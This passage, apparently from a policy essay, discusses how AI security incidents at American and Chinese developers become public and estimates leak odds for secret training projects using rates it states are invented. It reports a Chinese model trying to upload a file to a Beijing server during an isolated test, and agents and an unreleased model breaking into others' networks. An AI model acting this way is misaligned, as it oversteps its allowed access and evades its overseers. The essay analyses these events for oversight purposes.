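In two comparable cases involving Chinese developers, foreigners made the discovery. Between July and November 2026, the American security company Dragos sent AI services nearly two million requests containing secret web links and monitored whether anyone opened them. Someone did after requests reached the Chinese developer MiniMax. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reported that one link appeared weeks later in a chat channel on a Chinese workplace app. MiniMax said that its security system had collected links and opened some to check for threats, and that it had stopped doing this. Companies that resold access to MiniMax's models warned their customers.

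In a second, smaller case, the Canadian AI company Cohere said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test, The Vanguard USA reported.

Foreigners could catch both cases because they were using Chinese models themselves. Neither resembles OpenAI's report on Hugging Face, in which a developer described how its own unreleased model attacked someone else. Two cases can't show how often Chinese developers have such incidents, or how often they keep quiet about them. Chinese models are somewhat behind in hacking ability, which might make break-ins rarer. Chinese companies may also tell only the authorities. On paper, the Chinese government hears sooner than an American state, because it requires larger cybersecurity incidents to be reported within four hours.

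### Accidents and deliberate breaches

The critics can fairly cite the record of 2026 in their support. All four incidents in the table became public within five months. After one became public, investigators and the companies themselves found more, and a state government took the country's best-known AI developer to court. Nothing comparable happened in the two Chinese cases.

But the table includes only incidents that have become public. If another company's agents broke into a network in May 2026 and the break-in takes nine months to become public, the table will not include it until February 2027. Any such table therefore understates the average delay, especially for recent events.

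All four incidents also had victims outside the company, who could notice the damage or had to be told about it. A forbidden training run on a company's own chips would have no victim. The company would have little reason to publish a report because nobody would be asking about the run, so exposure would depend mostly on the people who knew about it.

The number of people who know about a secret project may matter as much as their country. Suppose each American who knows has a 0.3% chance of revealing the project in a given year, each Chinese participant has a 0.03% chance, and these chances are independent. The table gives the chance that at least one person reveals the project within the year.

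| People who know | American project | Chinese project |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 26% |

These rates are invented, and real leaks are not independent. As the critics say, a company openly training a frontier model in the United States with a thousand contributors would have great trouble hiding a breach. A classified American project with 100 carefully chosen people would be about as likely to leak as a Chinese project ten times its size, and its chance of leaking would be well below the 50% chance of detection needed for deterrence in the earlier example. An American project would still be more likely to leak than a Chinese one of the same size, but a president who wanted to cheat could choose a small project.
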